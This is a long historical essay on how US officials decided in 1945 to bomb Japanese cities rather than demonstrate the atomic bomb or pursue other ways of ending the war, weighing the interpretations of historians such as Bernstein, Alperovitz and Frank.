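On 29 May General Marshall suggested to Stimson that the first bomb should hit a purely military target, such as a large naval installation. If that did not produce a complete result, the United States should name several manufacturing areas, warn the inhabitants to leave, and then destroy those centres. He wanted a clear record of warnings to offset the "opprobrium" that careless use might bring. Stimson was open to this. On 16 May he had told Truman that the rule of sparing civilians should apply, as far as possible, to any new weapon. On 30 May Stimson made Groves send for the Target Committee's recommendations, and he and Marshall rejected all three cities then on the list, objecting most strongly to Kyoto.

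A day later the Interim Committee chose differently. Its members and the four physicists of the Scientific Panel spent most of the morning of 31 May on post-war questions. Over lunch they talked informally about a demonstration but dropped the idea, largely on practical grounds. *The Interim Committee Report*, a page of the Atomic Archive, credits Lawrence with suggesting the demonstration. Marshall left at lunchtime and missed the afternoon's discussion of targets, so perhaps nobody put his proposal to the meeting.

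Stimson concluded that the United States would give no warning and would not concentrate on a civilian area, but would seek "a profound psychological impression on as many of the inhabitants as possible". Conant suggested targeting an essential arms factory with a big workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". This might reconcile Stimson's aims, since a remote factory would have had too few witnesses and a residential district would have been an openly civilian target. According to Burr, the historian Barton Bernstein regards the choice as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because the people in those houses would include women and children.

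On 1 June the committee met executives of four companies involved in the project, who strengthened its belief that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in building the necessary plants. It then recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, but left the final choice of target to the military. Stimson took this advice to Truman on 6 June and repeated his dislike of area bombing. He did not want the United States to get "the reputation of outdoing Hitler in atrocities", and he was also a little afraid that the air force would leave no undamaged city on which the new weapon could "show its strength". He seems to have held both worries sincerely, although they conflicted.

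The war plant made the recommendation easier for Stimson to accept, but the people planning the attack had already decided not to aim at one. On 28 May the Target Committee had agreed to ignore the industrial areas of the chosen cities, because they were small and scattered around the edges, and to put the first bomb in the centre. Malloy concludes that Groves apparently kept this decision from Stimson and Conant. The air crews later picked aiming points that would do the most damage to the city as a whole. The Interim Committee had not quite recommended what happened at Hiroshima, though Malloy grants that the difference was in some ways minor, because both committees had accepted an attack on a city.

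### The Scientific Panel's answer to the Franck Report

The Franck Report reached Washington on 12 June, and Stimson's office asked the Scientific Panel for its opinion. The panel answered on 16 June with a two-page paper, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which Oppenheimer signed for all four members. The panel accepted much of the Franck committee's starting point. It wrote that the first use should help to bring about "a satisfactory adjustment of our international relations", but it also cited an obligation to help save American lives.

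The panel first recommended that, before using the weapons, the United States tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that it had made considerable progress and might have bombs ready during the war. It also recommended inviting suggestions on how the countries could cooperate to make the discovery improve international relations. It did not propose sharing technical secrets or asking anyone's permission. Bohr had wanted Roosevelt to talk privately with Stalin in the same spirit, and Oppenheimer had urged a similar approach when he met Szilard in Washington.

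The panel turned to the demonstration only after this. It wrote that some colleagues wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others wanted to save American lives through immediate military use, which they thought would also improve the international outlook. The panel felt "closer to these latter views". It could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

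This wording is more cautious than later quotations suggest. Four people reported that they could not think of a demonstration likely to work, which is weaker than saying that none could. Their standard was also demanding, because a demonstration had to be likely to end the war by itself. That was not the Franck committee's main reason for wanting one.

In the last paragraph the four physicists disclaimed any "special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that atomic power raised. The disclaimer was honest, but it undercuts the paragraph before it. They could judge how bright and loud an explosion would be, but by their own account they had no authority on whether seeing it would persuade a government to surrender.

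The Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June and repeated its own advice to use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant among other buildings. It adopted only part of the panel's diplomatic recommendation. *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, another page of the Atomic Archive, records that the committee concluded Truman should tell Stalin at their coming conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. At Potsdam Truman only hinted at this to Stalin and left out the invitation to suggest forms of cooperation.

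### Did Lawrence agree?

Oppenheimer's signature may conceal a disagreement among the scientists. On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, the physicist Karl Darrow wrote to his friend Lawrence to record something Lawrence had told him after Hiroshima, in case people later criticised Lawrence for the bombing. As Darrow remembered it, Lawrence had favoured a demonstration and had debated it with the other scientists for about an hour.

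Lawrence replied on 17 August, two days after Japan announced its surrender, and partly retracted his earlier account. He now thought the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes. He remembered Oppenheimer arguing most strongly that a demonstration would not be convincing unless it destroyed buildings. Malloy also cites Lawrence's recollection that Oppenheimer and Groves thought the only possible demonstration was to "attack a real target of built-up structures".

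Neither letter is very good evidence. Darrow was reporting a conversation second-hand, with the stated aim of protecting a friend's reputation. Lawrence wrote just after the surrender, when the other side of the argument seemed right, so he had less reason to claim that he had opposed it. The two men may also have had different discussions in mind. Ten minutes would fit the lunch on 31 May, while an hour would suit a proper debate within the panel. Lawrence may well have raised the idea at lunch, lost the argument and accepted the panel's paper two weeks later. If he still disagreed on 16 June, the only sign of it in the paper for Stimson was the word "closer".

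### Compton's argument about the next war

Arthur Compton had a reason for military use that did not depend on Japan. In the letter he attached to the Franck Report on 12 June, he argued that without a "military demonstration", meaning an attack on a real target, it might be impossible to convince the world that lasting security required national sacrifices. International control would require governments to give up some of their sovereignty. Compton doubted that they would do so unless they saw actual destruction, so bombing a city might prevent a much worse war.

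According to the Scientific Panel, the supporters of immediate use held a similar belief and cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one particular weapon. The Target Committee had a related idea. It wanted the first use to be spectacular enough to impress the world, though it did not connect this with international control. Oppenheimer had told the Interim Committee that he thought a hydrogen bomb was possible, which makes Compton's argument stronger. If governments would learn only from a ruined city, it was better for them to learn while the bombs were still small and only one country had them.

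After the war, the panel's four physicists wrote to Stimson that much more effective weapons would follow, that they knew of no effective military defence, and that the nation's safety could be based "only on making future wars impossible". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes their letter.

According to Burr, the historian Martin Sherwin argues that the Franck committee and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack on Japan to shock the Russians, but drew opposite conclusions from this. Compton's argument depends on frightened governments seeking agreement, whereas the Franck committee thought they would build their own bombs and trust the United States less. Compton was right that people react more strongly to a destroyed city than to a description of one, but a stronger reaction could lead governments either to seek agreement or to build bombs.

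Compton's argument also raises a moral problem. Taken by itself, it would justify bombing a city even if Japan were about to surrender, because the lesson was for the rest of the world. Compton did not rely on it alone, since he also believed that using the bomb would probably save lives in the war. But the people of Hiroshima had no part in the negotiations that their deaths were supposed to help.

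### Stimson's article in *Harper's*

By 1946 the bombings had prominent critics in the United States, among them church groups and the editor Norman Cousins, and John Hersey's *Hiroshima* had unsettled many readers. Conant thought someone should answer the critics. According to an essay on the history site Bunk, the resulting article drew on a memorandum by Stimson's assistant Harvey Bundy, whose son McGeorge wrote most of the text. Groves, Conant and several senior officials edited it. *Harper's Magazine* published the article under Stimson's name in February 1947, and newspapers across the country reprinted it. Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice*, a news report on the article, credited Stimson with making the record "explicit and complete".

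*The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) set out the fullest version of the case. The main American aim in the summer of 1945 was a prompt and complete surrender. Japan still had about five million men under arms. Its diplomatic approaches to Moscow were vague and assumed that it would keep important conquests. Stimson saw no sign that Japan's leaders preferred unconditional surrender to fighting on. He had been informed that an invasion might cause over a million American casualties, a figure that historians have disputed ever since.

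Stimson argued that to get a real surrender from the emperor and his military advisers, the United States had to administer "a tremendous shock" that proved it could destroy the empire. The shock would strengthen the Japanese who wanted peace. The emperor could order his people to stop fighting, but he needed a reason they would understand. Stimson regarded the Potsdam Declaration as the warning and the bomb as the penalty for ignoring it. Once Suzuki dismissed the declaration, the United States, in his view, had to show that it meant what it said.

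Stimson objected that a demonstration might fail and would use up a bomb when the country had "no bombs to waste". He also argued that destruction alone had not made Japan surrender. The Tokyo fire raid of March, he wrote, had done more damage and caused more casualties than Hiroshima, and Japan had fought on. (On current estimates, Hiroshima may have killed more people than the raid did.) He thought the atomic bomb was different because it was a "psychological weapon". He quoted Karl Compton's view that Japan surrendered because of "the experience of what an atomic bomb will actually do to a community", together with the dread of many more. If Compton was right, a desert test could have caused some of that dread, but without the experience of a bombed city.

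Stimson acknowledged that the decision had killed over a hundred thousand Japanese but called it "our least abhorrent choice". He argued that the fire raids alone, if they had continued until November, would have destroyed more life and property than the few atomic raids possible in the same period.

This is a serious argument, but the article is less reliable as a history of 1945. Stimson wrote that the Interim Committee had "carefully considered" a detailed warning and a demonstration in an uninhabited area, although the committee's 31 May discussion of a demonstration took place informally over lunch. He added a bracketed note to the phrase "without prior warning" that makes it seem to rule out only a warning about the nature of the weapon. He also quoted most of the Scientific Panel's paper, italicising the sentence about technical demonstrations, but left out its recommendation to inform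 Russia, France and China before using the bomb. His readers could not tell that the government had not followed one of the recommendations made by the physicists he cited for support.

In his 1947 article, Stimson wrote of shocking the small group of men who ruled Japan, but on 31 May 1945 the Interim Committee had talked about impressing the inhabitants of the target city. Malloy finds no evidence that anyone there considered how those inhabitants' deaths would produce a surrender, and the members had not agreed on surrender terms. Stimson does say in the article that he reached his conclusion independently of the committee, and he had certainly thought hard about Japanese politics by 2 July, when he gave Truman a long memorandum on how to obtain a surrender. But he did not mention the atomic bomb in the memorandum, which he later explained by the need for secrecy, and he asked that American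 bombing be "confined to military objectives as far as possible".

For years the article was the standard account. A study published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1957, and later reprinted by the U.S. Army, called it the first authoritative explanation of the decision.

### Later defenders, and what the panel did not know

Historians who defend the decision can now use papers that Stimson could not quote, including the Magic intercepts. They tend to put more weight on how far Japan was from surrendering. Burr shows how two of them, Robert James Maddox and Richard Frank, use particular documents.

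In a memorandum of 13 July, John Weckerling, an Army intelligence officer, offered three possible explanations for why the emperor wanted Soviet help. Maddox relies on it as evidence that senior American officials understood Japan to be trying to "stave off defeat" and not to be close to surrender. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, a historian of the war's end, replies that each explanation held some truth but none was entirely correct. He thinks the Japanese who backed the approach to Moscow really were trying to end the war. Both historians could be right, since Maddox is writing about what American officials believed and Hasegawa about what the Japanese intended.

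Frank emphasises an Allied estimate from early July that the Japanese army would accept a surrender only if it did not discredit the warrior tradition and allowed the military to rise again one day. He argues that no Allied policymaker could have agreed to that. But he is also among the historians who think Truman either failed to understand the bomb's power or deceived himself when he wrote in his diary that the targets were "military objectives".

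If Maddox and Frank are right, Japan's leaders were far from agreeing to terms the Allies could accept, and mild pressure was unlikely to move them. This weakens the case for relying on a demonstration alone to end the war, but it is a weaker objection to a demonstration followed by an attack if Tokyo refused to surrender, which is what most supporters of a demonstration had in mind. Rejecting that plan also requires showing that the demonstration would have taken too much time, used too many bombs or given up too much surprise.

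The Scientific Panel had none of this material. Oppenheimer later said, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan." The physicists did not see the Magic intercepts, and Malloy notes that no expert on Japan attended the Interim Committee's meetings. Critics reasonably conclude that the panel's most quoted sentence was a guess, but that does not make it wrong. The Magic summary reporting the emperor's wish for Soviet mediation is dated 12 July, almost four weeks after the panel's paper, and a summary from five days later showed that Togo, the foreign minister, still rejected anything like unconditional surrender. A panel that had seen both might have reached the same conclusion with more confidence.

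Secrecy had prevented the people who knew about the bomb from discussing it with experts on Japan. On 29 May Stimson discussed surrender terms with a group that included Joseph Grew, the former ambassador to Tokyo, and Eugene Dooman, the State Department's Far East expert. He wrote in his diary that the meeting was awkward because he could not mention the bomb in front of some of those present.

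## The case for ending the war by other means

Joseph Grew believed that the right surrender terms could end the war, and his plan did not depend on the bomb. Szilard's second petition similarly asked Truman to publish detailed terms before using the bomb. On this view, the Franck committee and the Scientific Panel were arguing over a false choice between demonstrating the bomb and using it militarily. The United States could also have promised to keep the emperor, told Japan about the bomb without demonstrating it, waited for the Soviet Union to attack, or relied on blockade and ordinary bombing. American officials discussed all of these options in June and July 1945. Most of them thought of combining several, which makes it hard to say how any one would have worked alone.

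### A promise to keep the emperor

In a memorandum of 13 June that Burr reproduces, Grew told Truman that failing to make American intentions clear would prolong the war and cost many lives. He wanted the United States to declare that Japan could keep the institution of the emperor. Japanese soldiers were unlikely to stop fighting unless the emperor ordered them to, and a demand that seemed to threaten the throne gave him and his advisers a reason not to give that order.

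Stimson came to a similar position by thinking about the invasion. At the White House on 18 June, he told Truman that a large "submerged class" in Japan did not favour the war but would fight tenaciously on its own soil. On 2 July, in *The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the President*, he proposed trying to reach these people before any landing. The United States, Britain and China, and the Soviet Union if it was by then at war with Japan, would publicly warn Japan of what was coming and offer it a chance to surrender. Stimson wanted the equivalent of unconditional surrender, and he thought Japan much more likely to accept if the Allies did not rule out a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty.

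The draft proclamation he enclosed made this offer in guarded terms. Japan's future government "may include a constitutional monarchy under the present dynasty", but only if the world was completely satisfied that such a government would never again aspire to aggression. The draft did not mention Hirohito himself, and it promised stern justice for all war criminals. Japan would also have to disarm, accept occupation and give up its empire. John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, who worked on the text, told Stimson on 29 June that the monarchy clause might cause trouble at home, but that the people who seemed to know Japan best saw very little chance that Japan would accept the terms without it.

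The best objection is that the Japanese army had its own plan for saving the throne. An essay from NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, cites an aide to the army minister, Korechika Anami. The aide thought the best way to preserve the "national polity", the emperor-centred form of government, was to win one great battle on the home islands, while Togo and others hoped to preserve it by negotiating before the Americans landed. According to Burr, Hirohito's biographer Herbert Bix argues that the emperor had also hoped for months that a last victory would bring better terms, and that clarifying his status would probably not have produced a surrender.

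The aide's reasoning can also support Grew's position. If officers wanted the battle to save the throne, an Allied promise to preserve it would have removed one of their reasons to fight. But they would have had to trust the promise, and a clause that depended on the complete satisfaction of the world gave them little reason to do so.

### Why the clause disappeared

The clause was still in the draft that reached Truman, though it had opponents throughout the government. On 7 July Grew argued over it with two assistant secretaries of state, Dean Acheson and Archibald MacLeish. General George Lincoln, who ran the Army's strategy and policy group, had warned in June that any wording that invited negotiation could prolong the war or lead to a compromise peace.

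Cordell Hull, a former Secretary of State, objected to the promise, and Grew (1945) forwarded his objections to Byrnes at Potsdam on 16 July in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State*. Hull granted that the promise would be appealing if it shortened the war and saved Allied lives, but he said nobody knew whether it would. He expected Japan's militarists to try to interfere. If the offer failed, he warned, the Japanese would take heart and "terrible political repercussions" would follow in the United States. He asked whether it might be better to wait for the climax of the bombing and for Russia's entry into the war. Burr thinks Byrnes was already inclined to reject the clause and that Hull may have reinforced his decision.

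Truman had shown the same concern about opinion at home. On 18 June Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, said that he feared no menace from Japan in the foreseeable future, even without an unconditional surrender. He argued that insisting on one might only make the Japanese desperate and increase American casualties. Truman answered that he had left the door open for Congress to act, but did not feel he could change public opinion at that time. *Hiroshima Nagasaki*, a book excerpt in The New Rambler, describes a vengeful public and senators such as Richard Russell of Georgia, whom the president would have had to persuade to accept any change in the demand.

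When Stimson tried again on 24 July, Truman told him that the United States could still reassure Japan about the dynasty later, through diplomatic channels. This suggests that he objected more to a public promise before surrender than to the dynasty's survival. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa concludes that Truman knew Japan would refuse a declaration without the clause on the dynasty and needed the refusal to justify the bomb. That is possible, but the evidence for that motive is indirect, while fear of the reaction at home appears in the minutes and in Hull's telegram.

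### What Togo and Sato wrote to each other

Whether the clause would have worked depends partly on what the Japanese government wanted in July, and the Magic intercepts are the best evidence for that. The exchange between Togo, the foreign minister, and Naotake Sato, the ambassador in Moscow, began around 12 July. In *The Japanese Minister of Foreign Affairs (Togo) to the Japanese Ambassador*, Togo (1945) told Sato that the emperor wanted the war to end quickly, but that Japan would have to fight on as long as America and Britain insisted on unconditional surrender. He instructed Sato to ask the Soviet government to receive Prince Fumimaro Konoye, a former prime minister, as the emperor's special envoy.

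Sato doubted that the plan had any substance. In the National WWII Museum's *Pretty Little Phrases*, Richard Frank quotes Sato's reply to an offer not to annex conquered territory, in which he asked what effect Togo expected from renouncing places that Japan had already lost or was about to lose. Sato also told Togo that if Japan really had to end the war, it first had to make up its mind to do so.

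On 17 July Togo admitted that it would be hard even to keep the Soviet Union out of the war. He still claimed that Japan could deal the enemy a severe blow, and he stressed to Sato that the request for mediation did not include unconditional surrender. Sato answered the next day that once the form of government was safe, the rest was "a matter of degree" (Sato 1945, *The Japanese Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Sato) to the Japanese Minister*).

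Two days later Sato sent a much longer plea. He wrote that Japan had lost control of the sea and the air, and that if the enemy burned the ripening rice, Japan's position would be absolutely critical. He said soldiers and civilians would fight to the last man unless the emperor told them to stop, but their deaths would not save the state or the emperor. Sato wanted Japan to accept most of the enemy's conditions and insist only on preserving the national polity. He knew he was contradicting his government, and wrote that he would accept being called a defeatist.

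Togo replied on 21 July that Japan could not accept unconditional surrender "in any situation". He also said that Japan could not yet name concrete terms because of internal and external relations. Sato would have to continue, because the cabinet had decided to approach Moscow.

Frank stresses that Togo gave no hint that a promise about the imperial house would help. He takes the exchange as proof that Japan's leaders were not close to ending the war, and he points to post-war interviews in which key officials admitted that they had never agreed on peace terms. According to Frank, even Grew saw the Konoye mission as a ploy to exploit American war-weariness. Gar Alperovitz, the historian who has pressed the case for alternatives furthest, disagrees. He thinks Truman and his advisers could see from the July intercepts that the emperor was ready to surrender if the Allies were more flexible.

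The best evidence for Alperovitz's side is a telegram that Togo sent to Sato on 25 July. Captain Ellis Zacharias, an American naval officer, had told Japan in a broadcast that if it surrendered unconditionally, it would receive benefits under the Atlantic Charter, the 1941 Anglo-American statement of war aims. Togo suspected propaganda, but he told Sato that Japan had no objection to a peace based on the Charter and that the difficulty was the enemy's insistence on the "formality" of unconditional surrender. He was responding within days to a slight softening of the American tone. But he wanted the Charter's benefits without the unconditional surrender that Zacharias had required for them, and he still named no terms of his own. On 2 August he told Sato that it was difficult to settle concrete conditions at home all at once.

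Togo may have been more flexible than he sounded, since Burr suggests that he was unable or unwilling to take a soft position in an official cable. Nobody had offered him the clause, either, so we cannot infer from his rejection of unconditional surrender how he would have answered a different demand. The cables do show that the Japanese government was still undecided. This weakens any claim that one sentence in the Potsdam Declaration would have ended the war in July, though the sentence might have given Togo and Sato an argument to use.

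### Telling Japan about the bomb

Ralph Bard sat on the Interim Committee when it recommended an attack without warning, but he broke with that advice on 27 June. In *Memorandum by Ralph A. Bard, Undersecretary of the Navy*, Bard (1945) wrote that Japan should have a preliminary warning of perhaps two or three days. He cited the United States' position as a humanitarian nation and the American people's sense of fair play. He also had a definite feeling that the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender.

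Bard proposed much more than a warning. After the Potsdam conference, American emissaries would meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast, explain the Soviet Union's position, give some information about the coming use of atomic power, and pass on whatever assurances Truman cared to make about the emperor. Bard thought nobody in the country could judge the plan's chances, that the United States had nothing in particular to lose, and that the only way to find out was to try.

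His argument is hard to rebut on its own terms, but it doesn't address whom the emissaries would meet. Frank writes that Japan's leaders had authorised only the approach through Moscow, and that American officials knew from decoded cables that the Japanese offering peace elsewhere in Europe had no such backing. Japanese representatives on the China coast might have lacked it too. Two or three days was also very little time for a divided government that could not settle its terms in three weeks.

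Bard's memorandum is solid evidence of his dissent. Some accounts add that he took his case to Truman, who replied that he had already examined the question of a warning thoroughly, but this conversation probably did not happen. Alperovitz cites evidence for it, but according to Burr, Barton Bernstein notes that Bard later denied meeting Truman about the matter, and the White House appointment logs support the denial.

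What McCloy proposed is even harder to establish. In accounts based on his later recollections, he suggested at the meeting on 18 June that the United States guarantee the emperor's survival as a constitutional monarch and, if that failed, tell Japan about the bomb. He remembered that Truman was interested but that Byrnes blocked the idea because he opposed any deal with Japan. The minutes record him saying only that the time was right to study every means of bringing out the influence of Stimson's "submerged group". They also mention "certain other matters", which may have meant the bomb, but no document records what anyone said about it.

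The later accounts are hard to reconcile. The State Department's editors, in a note to Stimson's letter, summarise a 1953 book in which McCloy wrote that neither Stimson nor the Joint Chiefs favoured a specific warning, partly because the bomb might not work. That summary attributes the resistance to people at the meeting and does not mention Byrnes. Forrest Pogue, another historian whom Burr cites, has McCloy opening the subject by asking "Why not use the bomb?", which does not sound much like a call for restraint. McCloy may well have proposed a warning. The recorded exchange between Leahy and Truman makes it fairly likely that the group discussed softer terms, but it does not support the part of McCloy's story about the bomb.

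Stimson, too, considered mentioning the weapon. His memorandum of 2 July left it out, but he explained in the covering letter that the draft would need changes if the Allies issued their warning in conjunction with the weapon's use, "as would almost certainly be the case". He apparently expected the warning and the bomb to go together, so his warning was not a clear alternative to the bomb. A memorandum on timing from late June supports this reading. It recommended issuing the declaration just before the bombardment of Japan reached its peak, and someone in or near Stimson's office wrote "S1", the code for the bomb, beside the suggestion.

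### Waiting for the Soviet Union

The best evidence for waiting is in the Joint Chiefs' digest that Marshall read to Truman on 18 June. According to the digest, Soviet entry might well be "the decisive action levering them into capitulation", either at once or shortly afterwards if American troops landed. MacArthur also wanted a Soviet attack from Siberia well before the landing. After meeting Stalin at Potsdam, Truman wrote in his diary that the Japanese would be finished when the Soviet Union entered the war.

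Relying on Soviet entry into the war would have required little new diplomacy, since Stalin had already promised to fight. Soviet entry would also have ended Togo's hope of Soviet mediation, the basis of Tokyo's only authorised peace effort. A later section covers the Soviet attack's effect on Japan's leaders.

Beforehand, American planners were much less sure than the quotation suggests. Marshall and Lincoln both coupled Soviet entry with an American landing, and Lincoln wrote on 4 June that the end of the war was "unpredictable". The historian J. Samuel Walker uses Lincoln's paper to show that policymakers did not count on a Soviet invasion of Manchuria alone to bring surrender. Historians also disagree about whether Truman's line about the Japanese being finished meant he thought the war could then end without an invasion.

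The successful Trinity test led Truman to reconsider whether the United States needed Soviet help. On 18 June he had wanted all the help he could get, but by 23 July he was having Stimson ask Marshall whether it was still needed. Marshall was not sure, while Stimson privately believed that the bomb would be enough.

### Blockade and bombing

On 17 June Truman asked himself in his diary whether to invade Japan or "bomb and blockade" it. The next day his military advisers told him that a blockade would also require a landing. Navy Secretary James Forrestal said that even a siege of a year or eighteen months would require the capture of Kyushu. General Ira Eaker, speaking for the air force, said that any blockade of Honshu, the main island, depended on airfields on Kyushu. He added that bomber crews suffered heavier losses when they fought without ground troops, and that delay favoured the enemy.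 Marshall did not think air power alone could force Japan out of the war, since it had not done so with Germany. According to the minutes, nobody proposed a siege without a landing.

That case became easier to make during the summer. Frank and Bernstein argue that by early August American planners were so worried about the Japanese build-up on southern Kyushu that they were reconsidering the invasion. If they had called it off, siege would have been the obvious alternative. Sato's fear for the rice harvest suggests that a siege might have worked through hunger, and that Japanese civilians would have starved. The later discussion of delay takes up those deaths.

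The most influential support for siege came after the war, in the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946). The Survey judged that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs. Its staff had set up headquarters in Tokyo in September 1945, interrogated more than 700 Japanese officials, officers and industrialists, and recovered and translated documents. They used this material to trace how a peace party had formed among Japan's leaders.

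Some Japanese leaders had concluded that the war was lost well before the firebombing. Between September 1943 and February 1944, Rear Admiral Sokichi Takagi studied Japan's losses of ships and aircraft and concluded that it could not win. The fall of Saipan, an island in the Marianas, helped bring down General Hideki Tojo's government in July 1944. In February 1945 the senior statesmen advised the emperor that Japan faced certain defeat and should seek peace. According to the Survey, leaders at the top had made the political decision to end the war by early May, but still had to carry it out against the militarists' opposition. If so, a few more months of hunger and bombing might have been enough to end the war.

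The Survey's evidence has large gaps. The Allies were holding Togo, Tojo and Tojo's successor, Kuniaki Koiso, for trial as war criminals, so the Survey could not question them, and Anami had killed himself. The staff did not interview Hirohito because they thought other witnesses had already established what he did. They believed testimony from the missing men would not have changed the general picture. That is difficult to accept, because Togo had run the approach to Moscow and Anami had held one of the six votes on the Supreme War Council.

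The surviving witnesses were speaking to an occupying power, so they also had reason to present themselves as men who had long wanted peace. The Survey was assigned to assess air power and help plan the future American armed forces. Although its officers in Japan were civilians, a finding that bombing and blockade had nearly won the war by themselves was not neutral in 1946, so it deserves more scrutiny.

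The July cables cast more specific doubt on the claim that Japan's leaders had decided in May to end the war. In August, Togo still could not name terms, and Sato was still urging the leaders to make up their minds. Bernstein, Frank and Hasegawa, who disagree about much else, all conclude from the late intercepts that Japan was far from ready to surrender. The Survey could still be right, because a government unready in early August might have given in by December. But its date is an estimate about a situation that never arose, and testimony about what Japan's leaders had wanted could not show how long they would have held out.

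### Alperovitz and atomic diplomacy

Anyone who argues that Truman had other ways to end the war has to explain why he did not take them. Alperovitz answers that Truman and his advisers wanted to use the bomb to influence the Soviet Union. In Burr's summary, Alperovitz attributes to them a "two-step logic", in which they recognised that softer surrender terms and a Soviet declaration of war would together be enough to make Japan give up. Because they had time to try this before the November landing and did not, Alperovitz concludes that ending the war cannot have been their main reason for using the bomb, and that anti-Soviet considerations weighed most heavily.

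There is good evidence that Truman, Stimson and Byrnes thought the bomb would strengthen their hand with the Soviet Union. In May Stimson told McCloy that the United States held a "royal straight flush" in dealing with Moscow, and the next day Stimson called the bomb the "master card". On 21 May Truman told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to the Soviet Union, that he wanted to delay his meeting with Stalin until July, after the first test. On 6 June Truman and Stimson agreed that any atomic partnership with Moscow would depend on Soviet concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. When Truman read the full account of the Trinity test at Potsdam, Stimson found him "tremendously pepped up". Byrnes had already told Szilard that American military power might make the Soviet Union easier to manage.

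Robert James Maddox disputes some of this evidence. He denies that Truman timed the Potsdam conference to intimidate the Soviet Union, as does Gabriel Kolko, a historian with very different politics. Maddox also rejects the first part of Alperovitz's argument, because he thinks American officials understood that Japan was not close to surrender. If they did not believe softer terms would work, no hidden motive is needed to explain why they did not offer them.

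Walker replies by pointing to the reasons officials gave at the time. They were unsure that Soviet entry would end the war, and they feared that altering the demand for unconditional surrender would prolong it. Lincoln's papers support Walker on both points, as does Hull's telegram. The dangers Hull named were encouraging Japan and causing anger at home, and he did not mention leverage over Moscow.

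Anti-Soviet motives could also be a reason to offer Japan softer terms. Herbert Hoover, the former president, wanted a compromise peace partly to limit Soviet influence in Asia. Stimson, who fought hard for the clause letting Japan keep its emperor, opposed bombing Kyoto partly because it might turn the Japanese towards the Russians. An administration whose chief aim was to contain the Soviet Union had a reason to offer the clause early and try to end the war before Stalin joined it. Alperovitz can answer that this would have sacrificed the demonstration of American power, but he then needs evidence that Truman or Byrnes refused the clause for that reason, and the diary entries on leverage do not provide it.

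Bernstein accepts more of Alperovitz's evidence than Maddox does. He agrees that senior officials expected the bomb to help them with Moscow, but gives this less weight than Alperovitz does. In his view, Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and his advisers regarded it as a legitimate weapon. They saw no reason to look for ways to avoid using it, so they could pass over Grew's promise and Bard's warning without deciding that impressing Stalin mattered more.

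## The view that no real choice was made

If Bernstein is right that American officials took the bomb's use for granted, then nobody in authority ever weighed bombing a city against demonstrating the bomb in a desert, and it makes little sense to ask which motive was decisive. The Manhattan Project had been running for more than two years when Truman became president, and its leaders already had a schedule. In the report he brought to the White House on 25 April, Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan" and that the first gun-type bomb should be ready about 1 August.

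### A plan already under way

Bernstein holds that Truman never questioned the bomb's use. Burr pairs him with Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, who writes that Truman's decision was "a decision not to override previous plans to use the bomb". Norris's claim is easier to support because it concerns only what Truman did, while Bernstein's also concerns what Truman thought. Groves later described the president's part as "noninterference". He had an interest in saying so, because it presented him as the man who ran the operation.

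In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein (2025) takes the argument further than anyone else, claiming that Truman did not even understand what he was leaving alone. The papers Wellerstein posted to accompany the book include the two that Truman received on 25 April. Groves's report covered subjects from uranium supplies to the plan of operations in 23 pages, and the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. Over a decade later, Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. Stimson's memorandum was only three pages long, but it dealt mostly with the danger of an arms race and the need for international control. A new president could easily have left that meeting without realising that he had a choice to make about Japan.

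But the plan was less settled than Groves claimed. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed only that they might use the bomb on Japan, and as late as 29 May 1945 Marshall was suggesting a naval base as the first target. Marshall and Stimson questioned the choice of target, though not the use of the bomb itself. Bernstein sees them as still holding to an older morality, largely abandoned during the war, that forbade the deliberate killing of non-combatants.

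Sherwin and Alperovitz reject the whole approach, arguing that Truman made "a real decision" by choosing "between various forms of diplomacy and warfare". Good evidence supports this argument too. On 18 June Truman heard Leahy argue against insisting on unconditional surrender and did not take his advice. In July he let Byrnes remove the promise about the emperor, and he asked whether the United States still needed the Soviet Union. In each case he was choosing how to end the war, and in July he did so with the bomb in mind.

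The two sides are partly answering different questions. Truman chose among ways of ending the war, as Sherwin and Alperovitz say, but no known document shows him comparing an attack on a city with a demonstration or an explicit warning. In a speech to journalists in December 1945, he claimed to have done something like this, calling the bomb's use "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" and saying that he and Stimson had weighed it "most prayerfully" at Potsdam. Wellerstein thinks the speech misrepresents what happened. Stimson's Potsdam diary describes much less deliberation than Truman did, with the two men discussing Kyoto, the schedule and the warning to Japan.

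### What became of the objections

Stimson may never have read the report that Franck left at his office on 12 June, but he did receive its main arguments. On 26 June George Harrison, his special assistant for the project, sent him a memorandum in which, according to Burr, he summarised the Franck Report and reminded Stimson that some of the scientists objected to military use of the bomb. Harrison also told him that many scientists, whether or not they supported Franck, recommended telling Stalin about the bomb before using it. The Interim Committee had already endorsed that idea, which was the one part of the scientists' advice that the government could follow without changing the plan of attack.

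Szilard's petition moved more slowly. He gave it to Compton, who sent it to the Army on 24 July, and Groves did not deliver it to Stimson's office until 1 August. By then the order to attack was a week old and Truman was still abroad. An official filed the petition, and Truman never saw it. Groves's delay looks deliberate, but it probably made no difference, because even if he had passed the petition on at once, it would have reached Stimson's office around the day the order went out.

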